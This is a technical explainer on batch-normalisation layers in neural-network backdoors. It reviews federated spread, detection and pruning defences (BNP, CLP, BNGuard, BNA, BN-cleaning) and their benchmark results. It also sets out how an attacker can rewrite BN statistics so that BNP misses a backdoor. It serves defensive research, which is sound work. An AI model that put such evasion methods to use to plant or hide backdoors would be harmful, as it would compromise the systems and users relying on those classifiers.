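Researchers can also study BN's part in spreading a backdoor through federated learning, in which several participants, called clients, train a shared network without handing over their data. Each client trains a copy on its own images and sends it to a server, which averages the copies and returns the averaged network. An attacker who controls one client can poison that client's images, and the averaging then passes the backdoor to the other clients.

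In a variant called FedBN, each client keeps its own BN layers and shares only the other weights. Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, tested whether this stops the backdoor from spreading. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients so that each had a different mixture of classes, and trained for 1,000 rounds with ten clients per round. One malicious client took part in every tenth round. Half of its images carried the trigger, or 0.55% of all training images.

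When the clients shared all of a ResNet-18, the Blended attack had an ASR of 97.5% and *BadNets* had 89.2%. When each client kept its own BN layers, the ASR fell below 20% for all four attacks Qin and colleagues tried. They suggest that the shared weights still learn to detect the trigger, but that another client's BN layers don't pass the signal on the way the attacker's do.

The protection depended on the clients having different data. When every client had the same mixture of classes, local BN layers gave a ResNet-18 no protection against the Blended attack. This fits Qin and colleagues' explanation, because clients with similar images should end up with similar BN layers.

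They also tested the two parts of a BN layer separately. When the clients kept only their recorded statistics local and shared the scale and shift, the Blended attack's ASR on the ResNet-18 rose to 90%. When the clients shared the statistics and kept the scale and shift local, the ASR was even lower than with fully local BN layers. The learned scale and shift therefore seem to matter more than the recorded statistics in spreading a backdoor from one client to another, though both arrangements reduced the ResNet-18's clean accuracy.

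Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) later found in *BapFL* that FedBN provided "negligible defense" on three datasets when they poisoned only the data, as Qin and colleagues had done. It is unclear why the two results disagree, but differences in the clients' data could be part of the reason, given how much they mattered in Qin and colleagues' own experiments.

Both studies found better protection when each client kept its final classification layer local instead. This defence failed when the attacker also controlled how the malicious client trained. Ye and colleagues left that client's final layer unpoisoned and put the backdoor in the shared layers, reaching an attack success rate of 94.21% on MNIST and 58.89% on CIFAR-10.

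A local final layer gives more protection than local BN layers, so the benefit seems to come from not sharing part of the network rather than from anything particular to BN. Neither study trained a version without BN, so the federated results can't show whether BN made the malicious client's backdoor easier to plant.

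## What trace does a backdoor leave in the batch-normalisation layers?

A BN layer records the mean and variance of each channel over the training images, including any that carried a trigger. In most channels the trigger makes little difference. But in backdoor neurons, the few channels that a backdoor depends on, triggered images can produce very different values from clean ones, which shifts the recorded mean and variance away from those of clean images. A defender who has some clean images can look for this mismatch and remove the channels where it is largest.

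### Clean and triggered values in a backdoor neuron

Zheng, Tang and colleagues described this mismatch in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022). They planted backdoors in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, then passed 1,000 images through it, with and without the trigger. For each image, they recorded the highest value in a channel's grid before the step that sets negative values to zero.

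In an ordinary channel, the values formed a single bell curve, which hardly changed when the trigger was added. In a typical backdoor neuron, the values for clean and triggered images formed two separate curves.

### The mean and variance of a mixture

During training, a BN layer doesn't distinguish between the two groups, so it records one mean and one variance for both. Let ρ be the poisoning rate. Suppose a channel's clean values have mean μ꜀ and variance σ꜀², and its triggered values have mean μₜ and variance σₜ². The recorded mean is the weighted average

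μᵣ = (1 − ρ)μ꜀ + ρμₜ

If d = μₜ − μ꜀ is the gap between the groups, the clean mean is ρd away from the recorded mean and the triggered mean is (1 − ρ)d away on the other side. The variance is the average squared distance from the recorded mean, so each group contributes its own variance plus the square of its distance:

σᵣ² = (1 − ρ)(σ꜀² + ρ²d²) + ρ(σₜ² + (1 − ρ)²d²)

which simplifies to

σᵣ² = (1 − ρ)σ꜀² + ρσₜ² + ρ(1 − ρ)d²

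The last term is the extra spread that comes from having two groups, and it grows with the square of the gap.

To compare the recorded statistics with those of clean images, Zheng and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. If both are treated as bell curves, it is

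D = log(σᵣ / σ꜀) + (σ꜀² + (μ꜀ − μᵣ)²) / (2σᵣ²) − 1/2

Suppose a backdoor neuron's clean values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and its triggered values have a mean of 5 and a variance of 1. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the recorded mean is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the recorded variance is 1 + 0.09 × 25 = 3.25. The same calculation at other rates gives:

| Poisoning rate | Recorded mean | Recorded variance | Divergence |
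|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.012 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 2.19 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 3.25 | 0.28 |

With a tenth as many poisoned images, the divergence is about 23 times smaller.

The example also assumes that the trigger raises every value in the channel's grid, which a small patch might not do. The statistics cover every position in the grid, so a patch that raised only one of the 16 positions in a 4 × 4 grid would affect about 0.6% of the channel's values at a poisoning rate of 10%. The divergence would then be only about 0.005.

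### Pruning the channels that don't match

Zheng and colleagues turned this into a defence called BN statistics-based pruning (BNP). It needs the suspect network and a small set of clean images, and works as follows:

1. Pass the clean images through the network and compute every channel's mean and variance at each BN layer.
2. Calculate the divergence between these and the recorded statistics.
3. For each layer, find the mean and standard deviation of its channels' divergences.
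4. Set the layer's threshold at the mean plus u standard deviations. Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and u = 4 on TinyImageNet.
5. Prune every channel above the threshold by setting its convolution weights to zero.

The network needs no further training. Pruning isn't the only possible response, since a defender could also keep the channel and correct its statistics.

Suppose 63 of a layer's 64 channels have a divergence of 0.01 and the last has 0.28. The mean is 0.014 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so with u = 3 the threshold is about 0.115 and BNP removes only the last channel.

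BNP works only if the backdoor is concentrated in a few of a layer's channels, because the threshold depends on the other channels in the layer. If more than a tenth of the channels had the same raised divergence, the standard deviation would be so large that none of them would exceed the threshold at u = 3. The threshold also can't show whether a network has a backdoor, because some channels in a clean network may exceed it by chance.

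Backdoors seem to be concentrated in a few channels, at least in the simpler attacks. In a test on CIFAR-10, the researchers adjusted u until the attack success rate fell below 10%. BNP had to remove only two channels for Blended, three for BadNets and six for Refool, but 71 for the clean-label attack.

They also designed a method for a defender who has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which images are poisoned. Entropy-based pruning (EP) passes the whole set through the network and looks for channels whose values don't form a single bell curve. It rescales each channel's values to a variance of 1 and then calculates their differential entropy,

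h = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz

where p(z) is the density of the values. Among all distributions with the same variance, the bell curve has the highest entropy, so a channel with two groups scores lower. The backdoor neuron in the example would score about 1.15 at a poisoning rate of 10%, compared with 1.42 for a bell curve. EP prunes the channels whose entropy is more than u standard deviations below their layer's average. It doesn't use the recorded statistics, so it would also work on a network without BN.

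### How well BNP removes backdoors

Zheng and colleagues tested both methods on a ResNet-18 with a poisoning rate of 10%. The attacks included two versions of *BadNets*, one with a single target class and one that moves every class up by one. On TinyImageNet they added a sample-specific attack, which gives each image its own invisible trigger. The table shows the figures before and after BNP:

| Attack | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ASR, TinyImageNet | Clean accuracy, TinyImageNet |
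|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets*, one target | 100% → 1.60% | 93.9% → 93.6% | 97.4% → 1.60% | 61.4% → 61.6% |
| *BadNets*, all classes | 93.9% → 0.72% | 94.6% → 94.3% | – | – |
| Clean-label | 98.8% → 7.03% | 95.0% → 94.1% | 56.6% → 0.05% | 65.6% → 64.9% |
| WaNet | 99.7% → 3.39% | 94.1% → 94.1% | 100% → 0.01% | 61.5% → 61.6% |
| Blended | 99.6% → 2.71% | 94.2% → 94.2% | 99.8% → 0.85% | 62.9% → 60.8% |
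| Refool | 98.4% → 6.48% | 94.2% → 93.7% | 80.6% → 23.79% | 53.3% → 52.4% |
| Input-aware | 97.9% → 0.64% | 93.9% → 93.2% | 98.3% → 0.60% | 61.4% → 61.3% |
| Sample-specific | – | – | 99.8% → 0.01% | 66.5% → 64.6% |

These reductions are large, and clean accuracy falls very little. By comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on 500 clean images left the clean-label attack with an ASR of 95.7% on CIFAR-10. The paper's text slightly overstates the results, giving an ASR below 1% for both methods on CIFAR-10 when BNP achieved that against only two of the seven attacks. For both methods, the single-target *BadNets* results after pruning are also identical on the two datasets to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

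BNP and EP failed most clearly against Refool, which still succeeded on TinyImageNet 23.79% of the time after BNP and 17.07% after EP. A rival method, adversarial neuron pruning, cut the rate to 0.21%. It selects channels where a small disturbance does the most harm to the network's predictions, so it doesn't need the trigger to leave a trace in the statistics. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Refool's clean and triggered values are closer together, which would make the mixture harder to recognise. This is plausible because Refool's trigger looks like an ordinary reflection.

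BNP is fast because it passes the clean images through the network only once. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, it took 0.39 seconds, compared with 10.69 seconds for EP and 12.35 seconds for fine-tuning.

It can also remove the *BadNets*, clean-label and Blended backdoors on CIFAR-10 with just ten images, although the results varied more than with larger sets, and Refool needed more images. Ten images are enough partly because each one supplies a grid of values. With n independent values, chance alone produces a divergence of about 1/n, which is 0.1 for ten values but 0.002 for 500.

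### Fewer poisoned images

The recorded statistics become less informative as poisoning gets rarer. At PyTorch's default setting, they mostly reflect the last 22 batches, or about 2,800 images in batches of 128. About 280 of those images would carry the trigger at a poisoning rate of 10%, and only about 28 at 1%.

Further tests of BNP on CIFAR-10 used lower poisoning rates but kept u at 3. Pruning reduced Refool's ASR from 99.6% to 21.2% at a 1% poisoning rate, and the clean-label attack's ASR from 92.2% to 12.1% at 5%. EP also left both above 10%. BNP brought all the other attacks below 10% at both rates, although at 1% WaNet and Input-aware were already much weaker before pruning, and the clean-label attack failed to plant a backdoor.

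BNP therefore did better at 1% than you might expect from the worked example. One reason is that the threshold is relative, so a divergence of 0.012 is enough for BNP to remove a channel if the rest of the layer is much closer to zero. The results also don't follow the poisoning rate exactly, since Refool's ASR after pruning was lower at 5% than at 10%.

Corruption can also produce a mismatch, because it changes the statistics of the images that the defender uses for comparison. The researchers tested this by distorting a tenth of the clean images before running BNP on a network with a *BadNets* backdoor. The ASR still fell to 1.6% or less. But with simulated snow, clean accuracy fell to 91.0%, compared with 93.6% with no distorted images. BNP presumably removed some useful channels because the snow had changed their statistics.

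### How an attacker can hide the trace

An attacker who supplies the finished network can erase the mismatch without changing how the network behaves. In test mode, a BN layer is a fixed linear function, and many combinations of statistics, scale and shift give the same function. If the recorded mean and standard deviation are μ and σ, the attacker can replace them with the clean values μ′ and σ′ and then set

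γ′ = γσ′ / σ

β′ = β + γ(μ′ − μ) / σ

In the backdoor neuron from the example, the recorded mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.80. If γ = 1 and β = 0, the layer outputs 0.555x − 0.277. The attacker can change the recorded mean to 0, the standard deviation to 1, γ to 0.555 and β to −0.277. The output stays the same for every input, but the divergence is now zero, so BNP would leave the channel alone.

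BNP's designers pointed out this weakness themselves. It makes the method much less useful for checking a downloaded network than for cleaning one the defender trained on suspect data, because an attacker who only poisons the training images can't edit the BN layers afterwards.

An attacker who controls training can also try to bring the clean and triggered values closer together. The researchers tested two published attacks that do this. After BNP, their ASRs were 36.2% and 37.4%, far higher than in the ordinary CIFAR-10 tests. The first attack also reduced the backdoored network's clean accuracy to 87.5%.

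### Pruning without any images

Earlier in 2022, the same researchers had proposed a defence that needs no images. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues looked for channels unusually sensitive to their inputs. A small trigger has to cause a large change in the network's output, so they expected backdoor neurons to be among the most sensitive.

They measured sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in input that causes it. The exact constant for a channel deep in a network is hard to calculate, but it can't exceed the Lipschitz constant of the channel's own filter multiplied by those of all the earlier layers. The earlier layers contribute the same factor for every channel in a layer, so channels in the same layer can be compared by their filters alone.

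The calculation combines the filter with the BN layer after it. If the filter has weights w and receives input x, the BN layer outputs

γ(w·x − μ) / σ + β = (γ / σ)w·x + a constant

so the combined filter is (γ/σ)w. Suppose two filters have weights of the same overall size, 2, and both have γ = 1. If their recorded standard deviations are 4 and 0.5, their sensitivities are 0.5 and 4, so the second is eight times as sensitive as the first.

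Channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP) arranges each combined filter as a matrix, with a row for every input channel, and computes the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. It then prunes the channels whose factor is more than u standard deviations above their layer's average.

CLP detects a different trace from BNP. Doubling a filter's weights also doubles its recorded standard deviation, so the size of the weights cancels out of the combined sensitivity. The sensitivity is high when γ is large, or when the filter responds to something that varied little in the training images, such as a rare trigger. If a filter responded only to the trigger, the standard deviation of its output would be proportional to √(ρ(1 − ρ)), which is about a third as large at a poisoning rate ρ of 1% as at 10%. CLP's trace might therefore become stronger as poisoning gets rarer, whereas BNP's becomes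 weaker. Real filters respond to other patterns too, which would reduce this effect.

CLP should also be immune to the rewriting trick that defeats BNP, because that trick leaves γ/σ unchanged.

Zheng and colleagues tested CLP on a ResNet-18 against attacks similar to those in the BNP tests, plus the Trojan attack, which uses a trigger tuned to chosen neurons. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 98.7% to 2.8% and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%. On TinyImageNet, the ASR fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and clean accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. The Input-aware attack remained the most effective, with an ASR of 9.9% on CIFAR-10 and 8.7% on TinyImageNet. The procedure took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

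They also varied the poisoning rate between 1% and 10% on CIFAR-10. Some of the results for the two extremes appear to be swapped in the paper's table, so it's hard to tell whether rarer triggers helped or hindered CLP. But the ASR after pruning was never much above 10% at any poisoning rate.

Choosing u is harder. The default was 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on TinyImageNet. In tests with *BadNets*, values between 3 and 4 worked reasonably well for most architectures, but the best value for a 16-layer VGG was about 9, which didn't suit the others. Someone with no images can't check whether a chosen value has removed the backdoor or damaged the network, so a defender would want at least some clean images to measure the loss of accuracy.

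CLP's main premise also has exceptions. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) measured how much each filter in a backdoored ResNet-18 contributed to clean accuracy and to the backdoor, using six attacks. Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters equally useful for clean images. However, some filters served both purposes, so pruning them would also reduce clean accuracy. Two more advanced attacks, DFST and LIRA, could produce backdoor filters with small weights, which were hard to tell apart from filters the network barely used. This suggests that an attacker can avoid leaving unusually large filters, although it isn't a direct test of CLP because Li and colleagues measured the convolution weights without the BN scale.

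### Screening updates in federated learning

In federated learning, a server can compare the BN statistics of many clients instead of comparing one network with clean images. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) describes a defence called BNGuard that does this.

They designed it for backdoors whose trigger is a whole object unrelated to the network's task. For example, malicious clients might add images of handwritten digits to a set of CIFAR-10 photographs and label all the digits as aeroplanes. The trained network would then classify any such digit as an aeroplane. A stronger version of the attack, called SoDa, first trains a clean copy of the network and then penalises the malicious copy for differing from it. This makes the malicious client's weights look normal to most existing defences.

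BNGuard takes the first BN layer from each client's network and reduces its recorded statistics to four numbers: the mean and variance of the recorded means across channels, and the mean and variance of the recorded variances. A standard clustering method uses these numbers to divide the clients into two groups, and the server averages only the networks in the larger group. This assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

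In the main tests, four of the 20 clients were malicious and had replaced 30% of their images. Without a defence, SoDa's attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was 99.0%. BNGuard reduced it to between 6.7% and 8.7% when clients had different mixtures of classes. This is close to the 5.9% that remained with a perfect filter when the data was evenly divided. On CIFAR-100, BNGuard cut the ASR to 0.12% or less. It also worked when the unrelated images were of clothing or house numbers, and when the main task was to recognise German traffic signs.

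The server accepted an average of 1.5% of malicious updates when it used the first BN layer, and more than half when it used the middle or last one. Xu and colleagues explain that the first layer is closest to the original image, and that later layers can hide the difference.

BNGuard therefore seems to detect unusual images rather than the backdoor itself. White digits on a black background have very different brightness and contrast from colour photographs, so they change the first layer's statistics much as a strong corruption would. A small patch on an ordinary photograph would change them far less, and Xu and colleagues didn't test BNGuard on such triggers. The server might also reject an honest client whose camera often photographs fog. In the tests, clients had different mixtures of classes, but not images with different styles or corruptions.

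### Purifying malware classifiers

BN statistics can also help to remove backdoors from networks that don't process images. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) applied them to networks that classify programs as malware or benign. The paper found that the trigger shifts the values of certain neurons in a backdoored malware classifier, as it does in an image classifier, and that the shift grows from layer to layer.

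The PBP method uses a small set of clean programs in two phases. In the first, it trains a new network from scratch to classify the programs while matching the means and variances in the backdoored network's BN layers. It then identifies the parameters that had the largest gradients during this training. Matching these statistics is meant to force the new network to rebuild part of the backdoor, so the parameters with the largest gradients are probably the ones the backdoor uses.

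In the second phase, PBP adds random noise to the backdoored network's weights and fine-tunes the network on the clean programs. In every other round, it also takes a step that reverses the update direction for the suspect parameters, pushing them away from values that would restore the backdoor.

The paper describes the first phase as using the recorded statistics, but the formula uses statistics computed on the current batch. Only the recorded statistics would reflect the mixture of clean and triggered data, so the difference affects whether PBP relies on the same trace as BNP.

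Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP on two attacks that leave the labels of the poisoned programs unchanged. The "explanation-guided" attack tries to disguise any Windows malware, while Jigsaw Puzzle protects only one family of Android malware. The table gives the range across poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%, with a tenth of the training data available for fine-tuning:

| Attack | ASR before PBP | ASR after PBP | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
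|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-guided | 98.8–99.4% | 15.4–17.8% | 98.9–99.0% | 96.4–96.6% |
| Jigsaw Puzzle | 82.9–99.9% | 0.9–13.3% | 98.5–98.6% | 96.6–96.9% |

PBP reduces the ASR to "almost 0%", the figure given in the abstract, only in some of the Jigsaw Puzzle results. Even so, the five other fine-tuning methods in the comparison all left the explanation-guided attack with an ASR above 99%.

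However, that attack only partly depends on a backdoor. Its trigger consists of features that already make a program look benign, so it could fool even a network trained on clean data up to about 90% of the time. Besides removing the backdoor, PBP must therefore have made the network more likely to classify programs in general as malware. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to benign programs that the network now labels as malware.

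The Windows test set contains equal numbers of benign and malicious programs, so a loss of about 2.5 percentage points means the network wrongly flags roughly one more benign program in 20. That would be a serious problem for a virus scanner, because most of the programs it checks are harmless. On the Android data, 20 more passes of ordinary training raised accuracy to between 97.5% and 98.2%, recovering part of the loss, and the ASR stayed below 9%.

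## Can a backdoor be removed by changing only the batch-normalisation layers?

Changing only the BN layers can often remove a backdoor, at least in tests on small images. Two research groups cut the attack success rate (ASR) from around 90% or more to a few per cent this way. But both used images that carried the trigger or an estimate of it, which a defender rarely has at the start. Clean images alone may not be enough, and in some channels they could strengthen the trigger's signal.

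### Clean images or triggered images?

Take the backdoor neuron from the earlier example, whose clean values average 0 and triggered values 5, at a poisoning rate of 10%. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the layer's output for an average value from each group depends on where its statistics come from:

| Source of the statistics | Mean | Standard deviation | Output for a clean value of 0 | Output for a triggered value of 5 |
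|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in training | 0.5 | 1.80 | −0.28 | 2.50 |
| Clean images | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Triggered images | 5 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| Equal numbers of each | 2.5 | 2.69 | −0.93 | 0.93 |

If a defender found this channel with BNP and gave it clean statistics instead of pruning it, the trigger's output would double, from 2.5 to 5. The triggered training images had inflated the recorded standard deviation, which made the trigger less extreme after normalisation. Using only clean images removes that inflation.

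Statistics from triggered images bring the output for those images down to 0, but they also push the output for clean images to −5. If the next step sets negative values to zero, the channel is switched off for clean images. No choice of statistics can give both groups the output that clean images used to have, because the layer subtracts the same mean from every value.

This is a hypothetical example with one idealised channel. A real backdoor uses several channels, and changing the statistics in one layer alters the inputs to the next. It is unclear whether anyone has tested the prediction by re-estimating a backdoored network's statistics on clean images alone. Zhou and colleagues use triggered images in all their repairs and leave the search for other suitable data to future work.

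### How Batch Normalization Alteration works

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, proposed a defence called Batch Normalization Alteration (BNA). The defender has the finished network and a small set of clean images, but neither the training data nor the trigger. BNA works as follows:

1. For every ordered pair of classes, search for the smallest change that makes the network assign clean images of the first class to the second. A backdoor makes this change unusually small for the attacker's pair. If no pair stands out, leave the network alone.
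2. For each suspicious target class, estimate the trigger again, using clean images from all the classes that the attack seems to affect. Add this estimated trigger to the clean images.
3. Pass the original clean images through the network and record how the values in each channel are distributed.
4. Make a copy of the network and pass the triggered images through it. Adjust the means and standard deviations in the copy's BN layers until its distributions resemble the clean ones.

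The learned weights, scales and shifts stay the same throughout.

To compare two distributions, Li and colleagues sort the values into bins 0.1 wide. If pᵢ is the share of clean values in bin i and qᵢ is the share of triggered values, the total variation between them is

D = ½ × ( |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … )

D is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. BNA adds up D over all the channels and lowers the total by gradient descent. Counting values in bins gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the mean usually moves no value into another bin. Li and colleagues therefore replace the sharp edges of the bins with steep, smooth curves. The exact bin width and steepness made little difference to their results.

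They don't simply match the mean and variance, because real distributions are rarely bell curves and the trigger can change their shape. The general form of the method also clips extreme values. A channel's value z becomes

h(z) = max{ min{ (z − μ) / σ, ω }, ν }

where ω is the highest value allowed and ν the lowest. With ω = 3, for example, a value that would have come out as 8 comes out as 3. When a network already has BN layers, however, BNA adjusts their means and standard deviations instead of adding this function. In a ResNet-18 that means fewer than 10,000 numbers, compared with about 11 million trainable parameters. The clipping limits therefore seem to have played no part in the main experiments.

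The altered copy works on triggered images but not on clean ones. In the example neuron, making the triggered output match the original clean output exactly requires a mean of 5.5 and the old standard deviation of 1.80. The triggered value of 5 then gives −0.28, the same output a clean value gave in the original network, but a clean value now gives −3.05.

BNA therefore keeps both networks. It runs every image through the original network first and accepts the prediction unless it is a suspicious target class. In that case, BNA also runs the image through the altered copy. If the copy agrees, BNA accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it flags the image as triggered and uses the copy's answer, which is probably the image's true class.

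### The theorem behind it

Li and colleagues prove that this kind of correction works in a simplified setting. There are two equally common classes, labelled −1 and +1. Clean images are random points centred on −μ for class −1 and on μ for class +1, with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. The attacker wants images of class −1 to be classified as +1. The trigger moves their centre to −μ + ε and changes their standard deviation to σ_b. The network has one hidden layer followed by BN, and no step that sets negative values to zero.

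Take a channel with weights w, recorded mean m and recorded variance v. For triggered images to produce the same distribution of outputs as clean images of their true class, the statistics must become

m* = (σ_b / σ)m + (σ_b / σ − 1)w·μ + w·ε

v* = (σ_b / σ)²v

The paper omits the square from the second formula, but matching the variances requires it, and the later steps of the proof are consistent with it. If the trigger leaves the spread unchanged, then σ_b = σ and the formulas reduce to m* = m + w·ε and v* = v. The mean moves by as much as the trigger moves the channel's input, which is why the mean of the neuron in the worked example went from 0.5 to 5.5.

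The theorem concerns partial corrections. A number α runs from 1, where the layer uses its recorded statistics, to 0, where it uses the corrected ones. In between, the mean is αm + (1 − α)m*, and the standard deviation is blended in the same way. The theorem assumes that:

- the network misclassifies fewer than half of the clean images in each class
- the attack succeeds on more than half of the triggered images
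- the trigger doesn't increase the spread, so σ_b ≤ σ

Under these assumptions, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class rises steadily as α falls from 1 to 0. At α = 0, this share equals the network's accuracy on clean images of that class. At α = 0.5, the neuron in the worked example has a mean of 3, and its output for the triggered value is 1.11, down from 2.50.

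It is unsurprising that a complete correction works, since images that produce the same signals as clean ones should be classified equally well. The theorem also shows that an incomplete correction helps, which matters because a defender has only an estimate of the trigger.

Li and colleagues call their assumptions "very mild", which is fair for the three conditions above but not for the setting. The network they analyse has no step that sets negative values to zero, so it is a linear classifier, and every image shifts in the same direction. In a deep network, BNA can match the distribution in each channel separately and still leave the combinations of values across channels wrong, so the evidence for BNA is mainly experimental.

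### How well BNA restores the true class

The main tests used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For most triggers, the attacker poisoned 100 images from each of the nine other classes, or 1.8% of the training set. WaNet needed 900 per class. The defender had 100 clean images per class.

Li and colleagues compared BNA with six defences that change the learned weights. Neural Cleanse also estimates the trigger, but then trains the whole network on correctly labelled images that carry it. NAD and ARGD train the network to imitate the internal signals of a copy fine-tuned on clean images. I-BAU alternates between finding a harmful trigger and training against it. ANP is the adversarial neuron pruning mentioned earlier. MCR was designed for a defender with two backdoored networks, so Li and colleagues used a fine-tuned copy as the second network.

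These are averages over six triggers, for attacks with a single target class:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | Triggered images assigned to their true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 95.3% | 4.3% |
| BNA | 90.3% | 0.8% | 87.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 87.9% | 1.5% | 83.4% |
| ARGD | 87.8% | 2.9% | 83.3% |
| NAD | 88.3% | 4.9% | 81.3% |
| I-BAU | 86.7% | 10.4% | 73.4% |
| ANP | 83.6% | 18.1% | 63.7% |
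| MCR | 86.3% | 34.2% | 47.4% |

The last column matters because a network can have a low ASR and still misclassify triggered images. If a defence makes the network read a triggered stop sign as a roundabout sign instead of a speed limit, the ASR falls but the car still doesn't stop. With one trigger, MCR lowered the ASR to 29.0%, but the network classified only 9.3% of the triggered images correctly.

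BNA had the largest advantage when clean images were scarce. With ten per class, it reduced the ASR of a *BadNets* patch from 95.7% to 1.9%, and 88.1% of the triggered images were then classified correctly. Neural Cleanse left the ASR at 25.3%. On face photographs of 18 people, again with ten clean images per person, BNA reduced the ASR from 97.7% to 0.5%, while Neural Cleanse hardly changed it. Both methods rely on an estimated trigger, so the difference probably comes from how many parameters each has to adjust with so few images.

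The results were weaker for two triggers that cover the whole picture. Against Blended, BNA left an ASR of 12.8%, higher than with Neural Cleanse, NAD or ARGD, and the model classified 62.5% of triggered images correctly. Against SIG, the ASR fell to 1.6%, but the model classified only 33.6% of triggered images correctly. No other defence in the comparison led to more correct classifications for either trigger, so these images seem hard to classify correctly with any defence, perhaps partly because the pattern obscures the picture.

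BNA also did well on larger and more varied datasets, with some exceptions. The text reports an ASR below 1.3% "in all cases", but on CIFAR-100 a faint chessboard trigger still succeeded 5.2% of the time. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, clean accuracy fell from 86.3% to 79.4%.

Average clean accuracy does not show that BNA's errors fall mainly on the target class. In the single-target attacks on CIFAR-10, BNA flagged 98.7% to 99.7% of triggered images, but also 11% to 20% of clean images from the target class. The other nine classes were largely unaffected because their images rarely reach the altered copy. When the attack shifted every class label up by one, making every class a target, clean accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 1.3 for a single target.

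*Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) later added a comparison with two kinds of adversarial training, applied during the initial training on the poisoned data. Both prevented the network from learning the faint triggers, but visible patches still succeeded more than 90% of the time, and clean accuracy was only 81% to 85%. BNA's correction took at most 165 seconds on one graphics card, while training the network took about 20 minutes.

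### When the trigger estimate is wrong

BNA can't correct a backdoor that it doesn't detect. Li and colleagues defend this dependence on detection by pointing out that defences applied without it can damage a network that has no backdoor. On one such CIFAR-10 network, ANP lowered clean accuracy by 18.8 percentage points and I-BAU by 6.8. BNA detected no backdoor in the network and left it unchanged.

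In the detection step, however, Li and colleagues had more help than a defender would usually get. They used one search method for patches and another for fainter triggers. A defender who doesn't know the type of trigger would have to try both, and might get conflicting results. Their standard threshold also didn't work properly for WaNet or for the *BadNets* attack that moved every class up by one. In the *BadNets* case, the detector flagged an extra pair of classes that had no planted backdoor, which they needed a further check to rule out.

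An attacker might also try to reduce the shift that BNA corrects. Li and colleagues tested BNA against one published attack that does this by keeping the signals from clean and triggered images close together. BNA reduced the attack's ASR from 99.8% to 0.7%, and the model classified 85.0% of triggered images correctly, though clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points. This is encouraging, but the attack was not designed to evade BNA. An attacker who knew about BNA might instead target the detector, for instance with a trigger too complex to estimate well.

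### Updating the layers with triggered images

Zhou and colleagues instead extract their trigger from incoming images while the network is in use. They search each image for the smallest rectangle that, when pasted onto other images, makes the network give them the same class. If they find one, they cut it out and paste it onto a few clean images. They must therefore detect an attack before they can repair the network, but the trigger they extract is the real one or close to it.

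They then repair the network in one of two ways:

- **BN-unlearning** trains the network on the triggered images with their correct labels, but lets only the BN layers change. Gradient descent adjusts the scale and shift, and the recorded statistics update as usual.
- **BN-cleaning** only passes the triggered images through the network in training mode, so that the recorded statistics move towards those of the triggered images. It needs no labels and no gradients.

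BN-cleaning resembles the re-estimation used for corrupted images, except that the images contain the trigger instead of noise or fog. For the neuron in the worked example, ten batches of triggered images at PyTorch's default momentum would give the new images about 65% of the weight. The mean would rise to 3.43 and the standard deviation would fall to 1.34. The triggered value would then be normalised to 1.17 instead of 2.50, and the clean value to −2.57.

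Unlike BNA, the method of Zhou and colleagues uses the repaired network for every image, including clean ones. This can work because a small trigger hardly changes the values in most channels, so their statistics stay nearly the same. In the backdoor neurons, the values from clean images fall well below zero and the next step sets them to zero, which is much like pruning those neurons.

In their tests on a ResNet20 trained on German traffic signs, BN-cleaning lowered the ASR of a small patch to 0.26% with just one image per class. They also tested both methods on four attacks that don't use patches:

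| Attack | ASR, before → after BN-cleaning | Clean accuracy before repair | After BN-cleaning | After BN-unlearning | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | 98.0% → 0% | 99.94% | 99.90% | 99.87% | 99.30% |
| Blended | 99.9% → 1.1% | 99.33% | 93.01% | 99.77% | 96.21% |
| WaNet | 99.7% → 2.5% | 99.67% | 99.79% | 99.87% | 99.32% |
| SIG | 99.8% → 0% | 99.94% | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.56% |

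BN-unlearning and training all the weights both brought the ASR to 0% in every case, but BN-unlearning kept clean accuracy higher. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that adjusting fewer parameters is safer with few images.

BN-cleaning performed worst on the Blended attack, where clean accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points. Blended's trigger covers the whole image and probably changes the statistics of many useful channels, so statistics that suit triggered images fit clean ones badly. SIG's trigger also covers the whole image, but clean accuracy did not fall, perhaps because the trigger is fainter. BN-unlearning avoided the loss on Blended, which suggests that the scale and shift can compensate for the new statistics when labels are available.

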